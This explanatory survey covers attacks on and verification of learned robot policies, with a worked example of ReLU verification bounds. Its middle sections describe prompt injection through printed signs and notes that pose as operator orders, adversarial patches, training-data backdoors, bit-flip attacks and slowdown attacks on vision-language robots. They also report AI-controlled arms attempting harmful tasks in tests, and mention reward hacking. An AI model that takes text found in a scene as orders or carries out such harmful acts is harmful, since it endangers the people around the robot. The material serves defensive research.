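# Verifying and Explaining Learned Robot Decisions Under Adversarial Attack

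## What does it mean to trust a robot's decision when its inputs may be manipulated?

A robot measures its surroundings with sensors, chooses an action and carries it out with motors, usually many times a second. Engineers long wrote the rules for that choice by hand, but they increasingly use neural networks, which are mathematical functions with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers (weights, or parameters) that a computer sets from examples or by trial and error. Neural networks work in cluttered and varied settings where hand-written rules fail, but small changes in their inputs can change their outputs, sometimes drastically. A person who can alter what a robot senses may therefore be able to alter what it does. To address this problem of trust, researchers in formal verification try to prove mathematically that a robot's decisions stay within stated limits, while researchers in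 explainable AI look for ways to show people why a system produced a particular output.

An imaginary wheeled robot carries bins through a warehouse at 1.5 metres per second. A carton has fallen off a shelf into the aisle ahead. The robot must use a camera image and a distance reading to decide whether to stop or drive on. An operator responsible for a dozen such robots sees on a screen what it does, and perhaps a reason for it, and must judge whether to intervene.

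### From sensing to action

In the classical design, a robot processes its inputs in stages. Perception turns raw readings into a description of the scene (a carton, 1.8 metres ahead). Planning picks a course of action, such as stopping or going round. Control converts that into commands to the motors. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that engineers design and tune each stage separately. This helps when something goes wrong, because they can inspect what one stage passed to the next. If the robot hits the carton, they can check whether the carton was on the list of objects that perception passed on.

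Designs of this kind are still in use. In *TiPToP* (2026), a robot arm's perception module builds a three-dimensional model of the objects in view, its planning module searches for grasps and collision-free movements, and its execution module follows the planned movement without correcting it from new images. The system still relies partly on large pretrained networks, so an engineer can read what passes between the modules but not always what happens inside one.

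A single network can also do the whole job. The function that maps what a robot senses to what it does is called its policy, and a network can learn this function end to end. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016), from the chip company NVIDIA, describes a network of about 250,000 parameters that takes the pixels of one forward-facing camera and returns a steering command 30 times a second. No one labelled lane markings for it. The team intended the early layers to pick out features of the road and the last ones to steer, but after training they could not clearly separate the two functions. This left no point between them where an engineer could check whether the network had detected the carton.

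Vision-language-action models (VLAs) apply the same approach to a far wider range of tasks. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) defines a VLA as a system that takes images and natural-language instructions and directly generates control commands. This excludes systems in which a language model only chooses among ready-made skills. One early VLA, RT-1, learned from 130,000 recorded episodes of 700 tasks. Its successor, RT-2, started from a network already trained on images and text from the internet, a method that has since become standard.

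*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent VLA from the company Physical Intelligence that has about 5 billion parameters, roughly 20,000 times as many as the steering network. The model takes several camera images, the robot's joint positions and an instruction such as "clean up the kitchen", and outputs a short sequence of joint or gripper commands. Its prompt can also include a text description of the next step and a generated image of how the scene should look a moment later.

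Most warehouses do not use VLAs yet, but a few have started to. ITPro's *Will autonomous robotics leap forward in 2026?* cites Paul Miller, an analyst at Forrester, as saying that in most factory and logistics automation, either a person steers the machine remotely or the machine follows a fixed program. Constantin (2026), in *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots*, reports that the Polish firm Nomagic has a VLA working in customers' warehouses. By the company's own figures, it has roughly halved the rate at which robots stall and need human help.

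### How a policy is trained, and why its rules stay hidden

In imitation learning, the policy copies recorded behaviour. Bojarski and colleagues collected about 72 hours of people driving. For each frame, the network proposed a steering command, and a standard procedure called backpropagation adjusted the weights to reduce the squared difference between that command and the driver's. Recordings of good driving were not enough, because a network trained only on well-centred cars does not learn to correct its errors, and the car slowly drifts off the road. The team therefore added images shifted and rotated as if the car had strayed, each with a steering command that would bring it back within two seconds. π0.7 learns on the same principle, with training that raises the probability the model assigns to the recorded actions, given the images and prompt. Its recordings include failures and runs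 by other trained policies, labelled for quality and mistakes so that a user can later prompt for good performance. A warehouse robot trained this way would stop because people in its recordings stopped, and it would probably be weakest on obstacles that the recordings lack.

In reinforcement learning, the robot learns from a score instead of a driver's recordings. It tries actions, often in simulation, and a reward function gives points for the results. An algorithm then adjusts the weights so that choices leading to a higher total become more likely. The warehouse robot's designers might award one point for each delivered bin and subtract a hundred for a collision. That score doesn't show the robot how to stop, so training can produce solutions, good or bad, that no driver would have demonstrated. If the robot loses points only for contact, it can pass a person at full speed with two centimetres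 to spare and receive no penalty. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists such exploitation of a badly written reward, known as reward hacking, among the ways learned policies become unsafe. For imitation learning, it lists overfitting, where a policy fits its recordings too closely to cope with much else.

Neither method produces a readable rule. Bojarski and colleagues set out to avoid writing a collection of "if, then, else" rules, and ended up with 250,000 numerical weights instead. One cannot search these for the weight that handles cartons, because a typical weight affects the response to many different images, and the final command depends on very many weights combined through layers of multiplication and thresholding. An engineer can print out every weight and compute exactly what the network will do with a given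 image, but still have no short statement of when it stops.

### Attacks, specifications and proofs

Whether anyone can rely on such a policy under attack depends on the attack. A threat model specifies what the adversary can change, by how much, and what the adversary knows about the system. In the warehouse, one threat model might allow a printed sticker on the carton, another a change to the signal between camera and computer, and a third a reworded instruction to a VLA. The change is called a perturbation, and researchers often cap its size at some ε (epsilon) per pixel or sensor value. Small changes can have large effects. Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis*, gives an example in which changing one pixel made a network classify a red traffic light as green. Researchers have also demonstrated attacks on robots.

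A specification states precisely what the robot must or must not do. "Stop for obstacles" is too loose, since it leaves open how near and how soon. Manganaris and colleagues set out a notation, signal temporal logic, that makes such statements exact. With d for the distance in metres to the nearest obstacle ahead and v for the robot's speed, the warehouse rule could be:

□ ( d ≤ 2 ⇒ ◇[0,1] v = 0 )

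The formula means that it is always (□) true that, if an obstacle is within 2 metres, the robot's speed is zero at some moment in the next second (◇[0,1]). This rule does not prevent collisions, though it looks sensible. A robot that stops for an instant once every second and rolls forward in between can hit the carton while still satisfying the rule, and a proof that the robot obeys the rule would not reveal the problem.

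Testing runs the robot, or a simulation of it, on some cases and counts the failures. Bojarski and colleagues first tested their network on recorded video, which a simulator shifted frame by frame to match where the network's steering would have taken the car. This was a closed-loop test, meaning that each action changed what the sensors picked up next. The real car then steered itself about 98% of the time on a typical drive on New Jersey roads, excluding lane changes and turns. If each human takeover counts as six seconds, as the team assumed in simulation, that is about one takeover every five minutes. These results cover only the cases tested, and the team called for methods to verify the network's robustness.

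Verification is a mathematical proof that a specification holds for every input or starting state in a stated set. For a single decision of the warehouse robot, the set could be all images within ε of the present one. Even if the brightness of each pixel in a 100-by-100 grey image can only rise one step, fall one step or stay the same, there are about 3 to the power of 10,000 possible images. That is too many to test one by one, so a proof has to cover them all at once, which has been done for some networks.

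Falsification, a deliberate search for an input that breaks the specification, is good at finding faults, but as Manganaris and colleagues note, a search that finds no fault does not guarantee that none exists. A proof covers only the set of inputs it specifies. For example, a theorem about changes of up to ε per pixel does not apply if the adversary hangs a cloth over the lens.

### Explanations, faithfulness and trust

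*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an explanation as "the evidence, support, or reasoning related to a system's output or process". On a robot operator's screen, this might be a sentence or a saliency map, an overlay that marks the parts of the camera image that mattered most. The definition is deliberately broad, and an explanation can meet it without being correct. Correctness is covered by a separate principle, explanation accuracy, which requires the explanation to reflect how the system actually arrived at its output.

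Researchers mostly call this faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) contrast it with plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is to people. They argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. A person who calls an explanation good is therefore reporting on its plausibility.

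Measuring faithfulness requires an experiment on the network itself. Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) ran an early experiment of this kind on the NVIDIA steering network in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*. Their saliency method marked lane lines, the bases of parked cars and the grass at the road's edge, which are all plausible influences on steering. They then shifted only the marked regions sideways in the image. The steering command changed nearly as much as when they shifted the whole image, and much more than when they shifted only the background. This is decent evidence that the saliency map identified the regions that influenced steering, though the team had first widened the marked regions by 30 pixels, which makes the test less strict.

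Other tests rest on other assumptions. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem because the conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will be faithful in every case, since an explanation simplifies what it explains. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and particular inputs.

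The operator, meanwhile, needs calibrated trust, meaning reliance that rises and falls with how reliable the robot actually is. An operator who trusts the robot too much lets it roll towards a carton, and one who trusts it too little walks to the aisle every time it stops. Well-placed reliance doesn't show that the explanations are true, as a hypothetical system described by Jacovi and Goldberg illustrates. The system answers questions about a text and highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People do better with this system because the highlighted punctuation puts them off the wrong answers, yet none of the highlights has anything to do with how the system reached its answer.

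### Three questions about one stop

An operator who looks at a stopped robot may want to know whether stopping was right, whether the reason on the screen is the real reason, and whether the sensors reported what was in the aisle. Phillips and colleagues distinguish the first two questions, because a system can accurately describe how it reached a wrong answer or give a false account of how it reached a correct one. Kwiatkowska makes a related distinction in her mathematical models between the actual state of the surroundings and the percept the robot acts on, which is the output of a learned perception function. In her parking example, a network converts the vehicle's exact position into a grid cell, and it can choose the wrong cell. The warehouse has another possible source of error, because the network works from a sensor reading of the aisle, which may itself be wrong.

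A robot with a working camera may still drive into a carton lying flat if its training recordings never included a carton in that position. The carton appears in the image, but the saliency map marks only the painted lines along the aisle. Engineers find that the robot's command changes when they shift those lines in the image but not when they shift the carton. The camera reading and the explanation are both accurate, but the decision is wrong. The explanation is very useful here because it shows the engineers what the network ignored.

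Suppose the robot has a clear image and stops in time, while its screen shows "carton ahead". In the training recordings, staff had hung yellow tape from the shelf wherever something had fallen, and the network learned to stop for the tape. Without the tape, the robot drives on. A carton ahead is a good reason to stop, but it did not cause this stop. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) warns that an explanation can be objectively correct about the task and still be unfaithful if the model reached the same conclusion in a different way. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that an explanation that is both plausible and unfaithful may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who relies on a prediction of reoffending. In the warehouse, such an explanation gives the operator good reason to expect the robot to stop at the next carton even if there is no tape.

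The sensors can also be the only part that fails. Suppose the robot uses only its distance reading and stops when that reading is under 2 metres. The carton lies 1.8 metres ahead, but somebody has interfered with the sensor, which reports 0.9. Both figures are under the limit, so the robot is right to stop. The screen shows "distance 0.9 m, limit 2 m", which is the comparison the robot's computer made, and nobody has cause to investigate. The next day, the same interference makes the sensor report 6 metres instead of 1.8, and the robot drives on. The screen again accurately shows the comparison, "distance 6 m, limit 2 m". A proof that the policy stops for every reading under 2 metres would hold on both days.

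Some attacks are hard to classify as either a false reading or a bad decision. After a one-pixel change, the picture of the red traffic light is still accurate in almost every respect, so the error is in the network, and a better one might avoid it. With a false reading of 6 metres, however, no policy that uses only that number could do better. Phillips and colleagues also ask that a system report when it is outside the conditions it was built for, as a bird classifier should when given a picture of an apple. But 6 metres is an ordinary distance in a warehouse aisle, so the robot needs other information, such as the camera image, to detect the error.

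## How can an adversary change what a robot decides?

An adversary could make the warehouse robot hit the carton without tampering with its distance sensor. They could leave a printed sign in the aisle, drive another vehicle oddly in front of the robot, slip bad recordings into its training data or alter the weights in its memory. These attacks require very different levels of access. Anyone allowed into the warehouse can leave a sign, but changing the weights requires access to the robot's computer.

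Studies of these attacks usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack had the intended effect. Because robots also make mistakes when they aren't attacked, this rate should be compared with a control condition, the same trials without the attack. The rate also depends on how researchers define success. Some require the robot to carry out a particular wrong action, others only require it to fail at its task, and some score a written plan that no robot carries out.

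### Camera images and sensor values

An adversary who controls the signal between the camera and the computer can replace the whole scene. Robocurve, a US company that evaluates robot safety, published a test of such manipulation, RoboSpoof, in November 2026. According to Arab 48's *ثغرات في ذكاء الروبوتات* (2026), five general-purpose models (two from Anthropic, two from OpenAI and one from Google) each controlled a pair of robot arms, using images from three low-resolution cameras. The tasks were dangerous: stabbing a baby-like doll, putting a power strip in water, pouring water into a toaster, mixing two hazardous chemicals and pouring a drink that was really bleach. The models received the original images, blurred images, or images edited with AI to hide the danger, so that the doll became an apple and the toaster became a cooking pot. There were 12 trials for each combination of model,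 task and image type, or 900 in total.

ASCII's *人形をリンゴに見せると、AIロボットは刃物で刺そうとする？* (2026) reports that the models attempted the dangerous task in 81 of 300 trials with the original images, 263 of 300 with blurred images and 291 of 300 with edited ones. In the doll task, the instruction was to stab the object on the table, and the edited image showed an apple, so nothing in the image indicated that the model should refuse. The results for blurred images are more informative because blurring only removes detail, much as a dirty lens would, and adds nothing false. A cautious system could have declined to act on such a poor view.

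How much an attack can increase harmful behavior depends on how often the robot attempts harmful tasks without one. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* describes an earlier Robocurve test with similar tasks and unaltered images. Excluding the task of stabbing a doll, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 always refused, that model and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted 158 of 160 harmful tasks. That is 99%, compared with 27% without an attack in RoboSpoof. An attack could hardly have raised the 99% rate, so the large effect of blurring in RoboSpoof may not carry over to other models and tasks. Many attempts also failed, with Fable completing 34 of the 80 tasks it attempted in the earlier test.

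### Objects and text in the scene

An adversary can change what a robot's camera picks up without access to the robot's electronics. One way is to use an adversarial patch, a printed pattern that a program has adjusted until it pushes a network towards a chosen output. The adversary usually needs the network itself or a similar one to design the patch, but can then use it by printing it and placing it in the camera's view.

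*Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) reports a test on a small real arm. The arm was instructed to pick up a toy bee, and a patch on a nearby wall was meant to make it pick up a watch instead. Without a patch, the arm picked up the bee in all 15 trials. With the new patch it went for the watch in 8 of 15, and with a patch from an older method in 4 of 15. Both patches seem to have worked some of the time, but with so few trials the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Patches also depend heavily on the network they were made for. When the team transferred patches between variants of another VLA, at most 12% of the attacks succeeded.

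An adversary can use printed words to attack many models at once. Many robots now plan with a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text and returns text. Such a model can read, so a label can make it misidentify an object, and a sign can give the robot an order. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on printed stickers and a simulated household robot, cites a benchmark in which misleading text lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average.

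*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested signs of this second kind. In its threat model, the adversary can place a sign in view but cannot touch the robot or its software. The adversary knows the task and the developers' standing instructions to the model, and can test signs on the model beforehand. A program searched for wording and colours that worked across many views of a scene, since nobody can know exactly which image the camera will take. The team then tried the signs on new images of three tasks and on a small robotic vehicle whose path was blocked by another vehicle. For the robotic vehicle, they scored the commands that the models gave for photographs from its camera. The table shows how often each model's decision matched the adversary's aim.

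| Test | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone choosing a roof to land on | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Drone looking for a particular car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving decisions | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Real vehicle, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Real vehicle, sign to one side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

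InternVL, an open model, made the adversary's preferred driving decision a third of the time with no sign present, so the sign added only 18 percentage points. In the no-attack condition for the real vehicle, the team removed the objects that carried the signs as well as the signs themselves, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the words from that of a new object in view. Another of their experiments partly fills this gap, and in it the words clearly mattered, as did their appearance. On the landing task with GPT-4o, signs with poorly chosen words but optimised colours succeeded 6.3% of the time, signs with well-chosen words in plain colours 25.5%, and signs with well-chosen words in optimised colours 72.8%.

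Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, used a better control, a note reading "Have a nice day!" At the Singapore University of Technology and Design, they photographed a table with plastic fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets from above, and asked three models to plan a sorting task. A paper note on the table carried either the control text or one of 20 misleading texts. The 5,670 trials covered three models, three table layouts, three wordings of the operator's command and 21 notes, with ten repeats of each combination. The control note never produced the adversary's chosen outcome, while the misleading notes produced it in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B.

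The trials covered only 567 distinct cases, because the team repeated each combination with the same picture and with settings that leave little randomness in the answers. No robot arm moved during the tests, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash were no longer their makers' best models. The differences between notes are still large enough to be useful. Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked, while notes written to look like orders from an operator, a control system or a safety procedure worked in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command.

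A more detailed command did not protect the robot from notes that rewrote the sorting rule. The notes had no effect when the operator only named the basket, but they succeeded in 38% of trials with Gemini and 20% with GPT-4o when the operator spelled out the whole rule, possibly because there was now a rule to overwrite. Qwen's resistance may be fragile too. Its stated reasons seldom mentioned the notes, and Samarakoon and colleagues suspect that more conspicuous text would have more effect.

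### Another agent's behaviour

An adversary can also use a moving body to attack a robot. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Adversarial Policies*, using simulated humanoids in two-player contests, such as a runner trying to get past a blocker. They kept the victim's policy fixed and used reinforcement learning to train an opponent to beat it. The opponent could not change the victim's weights or directly alter its observations, but it could practise against the victim many times.

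Some trained opponents won without playing well by normal standards. One blocker fell to the ground and moved its limbs in odd ways, and the runner often fell over without being touched. The runner did much better when the researchers hid the blocker's position from it, which suggests that seeing the odd movements caused the falls. In the warehouse, a vehicle could similarly make the robot swerve by moving in strange but harmless ways. However, the simulated players received exact positions, while a real robot has to estimate them from noisy sensor readings.

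### Training data

An adversary can build a backdoor, which is a hidden response to a trigger, into a policy during training. They add examples that pair the trigger, such as an object or a word, with the behaviour they want. The policy then works normally until the trigger appears. The adversary needs access to the training data, or to a model before the robot's makers adopt it.

The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes GoBA, a backdoor attack triggered by an ordinary physical object. After training, the adversary needs no access to the policy and only has to put the object in view. *TMT* (2026) shows the effect in a simulated task where an arm should put two groceries in a basket. Under GoBA, the arm instead picks up and carries off a box labelled as toxic. Its movements look purposeful, so to detect the attack an operator would have to notice that the arm had picked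 up the wrong object. With BadVLA, another backdoor, the arm moves away from the groceries when a white patch appears. With DropVLA, the arm approaches correctly but the gripper opens at the wrong moment.

*AttackVLA* (2025) uses an object and a phrase together as the trigger for a long sequence of movements. It argues that backdoors suit this purpose better than perturbations, because training can teach the policy an action sequence it could not perform before, while a perturbation can only use what the policy has already learned.

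An attacker can also put a backdoor in the planner. Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* describes MuTRAP, an attack that a Binghamton University team presented at the IROS robotics conference in 2026. The team put a backdoor into the language model that planned a wheeled robot's actions. When someone asked the robot to cut an apple and added a two-letter trigger, the model changed the last step of the plan, and the robot brought a plastic knife down on a model hand. This filmed demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but does not measure how often it works. The team has built a plan checker, PROTEA, to catch such plans before the robot acts on them.

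### Stored weights

The policy's weights are stored in the robot's memory as bits, and flipping one bit changes one weight. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) assume that the adversary knows all the weights and runs a program that shares memory with the policy, and that this memory lacks effective error correction. Such an adversary might flip bits using Rowhammer, an electrical effect in which heavy use of some memory cells disturbs neighbouring cells.

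In simulation, a version of the VLA OpenVLA succeeded in 88% of 50 trials. Flipping three carefully chosen bits made it fail all 50. Flipping 300 random bits instead left its average success at 90% over five repeats, so the failures depended on which bits were flipped. The number of flips needed depended on how the model produces its actions. OpenVLA and a variant that outputs movements directly failed after one to five flips. π0 and π0.5, earlier models in the same series as π0.7, turn random noise into an action through several rounds of refinement, and they took roughly 100 to 300 flips to fail.

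The team also tested a π0.5 model on a real arm that had to place a block in a bowl. It succeeded in 14 of 20 trials with no bits flipped, 16 of 20 with 100 random flips, and none of 20 with 100 chosen flips. This is strong evidence that the chosen flips caused the failures, but the random flips were not a perfect control. They were spread through the whole network, while most of the chosen flips reversed the sign bit and almost all were in the layer that outputs the action. Flipping random sign bits in that layer would have shown more clearly how much the search for bits contributed.

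These attacks disabled the robot but did not take control of it. Gao and colleagues also tried to create a backdoor (a hidden response to a trigger) by flipping bits, but the model failed without the trigger too, which would quickly reveal the attack. *FlipVLA* (November 2026) presents backdoor attacks that use bit flips alone.

### Why a sequence of decisions is a different target

A classifier takes one image and returns one label, and an attack on it succeeds or fails there. A robot's decision changes its next input. Suppose an attack turns the warehouse robot half a degree to the left at each decision, and the robot makes ten decisions a second. A single error of this size is harmless. The heading, however, changes by 5 degrees every second, and the robot's sideways error after t seconds is approximately

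½ × v × ω × t²

where v is its speed and ω is the rate of turn in radians per second, here 0.087. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot is 26 centimetres off course after two seconds and about a metre off after four.

This assumes that the policy does not correct the drift. A robot that had learned to recover from straying, as the NVIDIA steering network did, would resist a brief disturbance, so the adversary has to keep the attack working on the new images that the drift produces. Burbano and colleagues measured how well attacks on GPT-4o carried over to new images in a drone landing task. When they designed a separate sign for each image, 84% of the attacks succeeded on those images, but only 48% succeeded on new ones. Signs designed for many views succeeded on 71% of new images. In a simulated flight with changing height, angle and light, a sign designed for many views sent the drone to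 a debris-covered roof in 92% of runs. Without the sign, the drone always chose the clear roof.

Gao and colleagues also attribute the failures in their simulations to errors that build up over about 200 steps. Flipping three bits changed OpenVLA's commands by an average of 0.105 per step, which they call modest. But the commands are typically only about 0.169 in size on the same scale, so large errors at each step may explain some of the failures. The longest tasks are better evidence for accumulation, because they failed after one flipped bit while shorter tasks took two to five, though the model completed only half of the longest tasks before the attack.

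Small disturbances can also defeat policies that cope well with ordinary noise. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) searched for sequences of disturbances that would make the neural network controllers of four-legged walking robots fail. Even state-of-the-art robust controllers failed significantly under some low-magnitude sequences. A random test could easily miss such a sequence because it would have to produce the right disturbances in the right order.

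Timing matters even when errors do not accumulate. If the warehouse robot needs 0.6 metres to brake and the carton is 1.8 metres away, it must decide to stop within 1.2 metres, or 0.8 seconds. An attack that hides the carton for those 0.8 seconds causes a collision, while the same attack in an empty aisle has no effect. A test that scores each image separately weights both errors equally. DropVLA exploits timing similarly, since opening the gripper matters only when the arm needs to hold something.

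An adversary can also delay a correct decision. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) examines text in a scene that makes a vision-language model reason for longer. If the warehouse robot keeps moving while the model reasons, it travels another 1.5 metres with each extra second and may hit the carton before the model decides it should stop.

### Simulation, laboratory hardware and working robots

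Researchers staged all of these attacks. The backdoors in *TMT* and the contests between humanoids were tested in simulation, and Samarakoon and colleagues used photographs. The tests with real arms and vehicles were closer to real use, but conditions were still controlled. UC Santa Cruz's *misleading text can hijack ai enabled robots* (2026) reports that the *CHAI* vehicle drove inside a campus building and that the team still planned to study conditions such as heavy rain. None of these experiments shows how often robots in everyday use are attacked or how successful those attacks are.

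In several hardware tests, the researchers also gave themselves access that an adversary would first have to gain. Robocurve edited its own camera images, and the Binghamton team planted the backdoor in its own planner. A collaborator of Gao and colleagues used software to write the altered weights into the policy, without disturbing any memory cells. The results show what an adversary could do with such access, but not how hard it would be to gain. Tests of signs and patches are closer to a real attack, because once someone has designed the sign or patch, an adversary only has to put up a piece of paper.

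Attacks on working robots could also be hard to recognise. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) put Claude models in control of a simulated robot in everyday situations with no adversary. One model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so this is not an estimate of how often it would happen in a home. But if a real robot did the same, investigators could not tell from the act alone whether somebody had interfered. They would need a record of the robot's camera images, instructions and memory at the time.

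## What can be proved about a single decision of a neural network?

A program called a verifier can sometimes prove that a robot would make the same decision for every input close to the current one. It does this by calculating limits on the network's outputs across all those inputs.

A network small enough to check by hand shows how this works. Suppose the warehouse robot chooses between stopping and driving on using two numbers, the brightness of the floor (x₁) and the nearness of the closest obstacle (x₂, which is higher for a nearer obstacle). The network computes a margin m, the score for stopping minus the score for driving on:

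m = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − 0.4

ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative number into zero. The robot stops if m is above zero. Its current reading is (1, 0.5), which gives m = 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6, so it stops.

### The problem in mathematical form

Suppose an adversary can change each number by up to ε. The claim to prove is then:

for every x₁ from 1 − ε to 1 + ε and every x₂ from 0.5 − ε to 0.5 + ε, m > 0

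These readings form a square around (1, 0.5), or a box if there are more inputs. If the adversary has already altered the reading by no more than ε, the original reading also lies in the box, so the proof guarantees that the robot would have made the same decision without the attack.

Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, treats such problems as a search for the lowest value of m in the box. If that minimum is above zero, the decision cannot change. A verifier doesn't need the exact minimum. Showing that m never falls below 0.2, for instance, is enough to prove that the robot will stop.

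For a robot with five possible actions, a verifier must prove that four margins stay positive, one for each action the robot did not choose. A steering network outputs a number instead of choosing from a list, so the verifier proves an upper and a lower limit on that number. It might show, for example, that the steering angle stays within two degrees of its current value.

The decision radius is the largest perturbation size below which a given decision cannot change. One way to find it is to run the verifier repeatedly with different values of ε.

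### Interval bounds

The simplest method calculates the lowest and highest possible values at each step of the network. At ε = 0.2, brightness lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and nearness between 0.3 and 0.7. Their sum therefore lies between 1.1 and 1.9, and their difference between 0.1 and 0.9. Both are always positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The lowest value of m that these ranges allow is 1.1 − 0.9 − 0.4 = −0.2, and the highest is 1.9 − 0.1 − 0.4 = 1.4. Because the range for m includes negative values, the method does not prove that the robot stops.

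The value −0.2 is impossible because the sum is 1.1 only when brightness is 0.8, while the difference is 0.9 only when brightness is 1.2. Interval bounds lose this connection because they keep only a range for each unit. Everett describes the method as fast but conservative, meaning its ranges are often much wider than the true ones.

Engineers can also train a network to suit the verification method. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) found that interval bounds can be loose for networks in general, but that a suitable training procedure adapts the network so that the bounds become tight. Their networks achieved the best verified accuracy at the time on several image datasets, outperforming networks trained with more sophisticated methods.

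### Linear bounds

Linear bounds, also called symbolic bounds, keep a formula in terms of the inputs. At ε = 0.2, both ReLU units receive only positive numbers, so the margin simplifies to:

m = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) − 0.4 = 2·x₂ − 0.4

Brightness cancels out. Nearness is between 0.3 and 0.7, so m is between 0.2 and 1.0, which proves that the robot stops.

At ε = 0.28, the difference x₁ − x₂ ranges from −0.06 to 1.06. The second ReLU can now either pass its input on or output zero, so no single linear formula is exact. A verifier can still enclose the unit between straight lines. The line through (−0.06, 0) and (1.06, 1.06) is never below the ReLU over this range. The network subtracts this unit, so replacing it with the line can only lower m. The resulting formula has a minimum of 0.01, which is just enough to prove the stop. At ε = 0.29, the same calculation gives −0.02 and the proof fails.

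CROWN, which Everett explains, does this through all the layers of a larger network. It produces two linear functions of the inputs, one never above the output and one never below it. The minimum of a linear function over a box is its value at the centre minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients. For 2·x₂ − 0.4 at ε = 0.2, this is 0.6 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.2. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes of the enclosing lines to raise the lower bound as far as it can.

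### Branch and bound

When linear bounds are too loose, a verifier can split the problem into cases. For the second ReLU at ε = 0.28, there are two:

- If x₁ is at least x₂, the unit passes its input on, and m = 2·x₂ − 0.4. The lowest possible nearness is 0.22, so the minimum is 0.04.
- If x₁ is less than x₂, the unit outputs zero, and m = x₁ + x₂ − 0.4. Both inputs are then at least 0.72, so m cannot fall below 1.04.

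Both minima are above zero, which proves that the robot stops. At ε = 0.29, where linear bounds fail, the minima are 0.02 and 1.02, so splitting still succeeds. The lower minimum is 0.6 − 2ε, which reaches zero at the decision radius, ε = 0.3. If the adversary lowers nearness by 0.31, from 0.5 to 0.19, m becomes −0.02 and the robot drives on.

The table shows the lower bound on m that each method gives. A number above zero proves the stop.

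| ε | Interval bounds | Linear bounds | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.28 | −0.52 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0.29 | −0.56 | −0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.31 | −0.64 | −0.08 | −0.02 |

Verifying a larger network works the same way, except that a case may need splitting again. The verifier calculates bounds for each case, discards the cases whose lower bound is positive and splits the rest. It stops when no cases remain or when it finds a counterexample, an input that changes the decision.

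A verifier is sound if every claim it proves is true. All three methods are sound when implemented correctly. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Interval and linear bounds are not complete because they can fail to prove a true claim, as linear bounds do at ε = 0.29. Branch and bound over ReLU units is complete because, once a case fixes every unit, the network is a linear function and the verifier can find its exact minimum.

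Verification is difficult because a network with n ReLU units can have up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. For problems in this class, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly (here, by running the network on a proposed counterexample), but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Verifiers can still be fast on many networks, but they will probably always be too slow on some.

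A verifier can also split the input ranges, which often works better when there are only a few inputs. If it cuts the brightness range at ε = 0.2 into four equal slices, even interval bounds give a minimum of 0.1 in every slice, which proves the stop. But for an image of 10,000 pixels, cutting each pixel's range in half would create 2^10,000 boxes.

### Collision avoidance for drones

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system that advises unmanned aircraft whether and how sharply to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory needed on board. They then explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 parameters. Its five inputs are the distance to the other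 aircraft, two angles and two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to either side, and the system chooses the advice with the lowest score.

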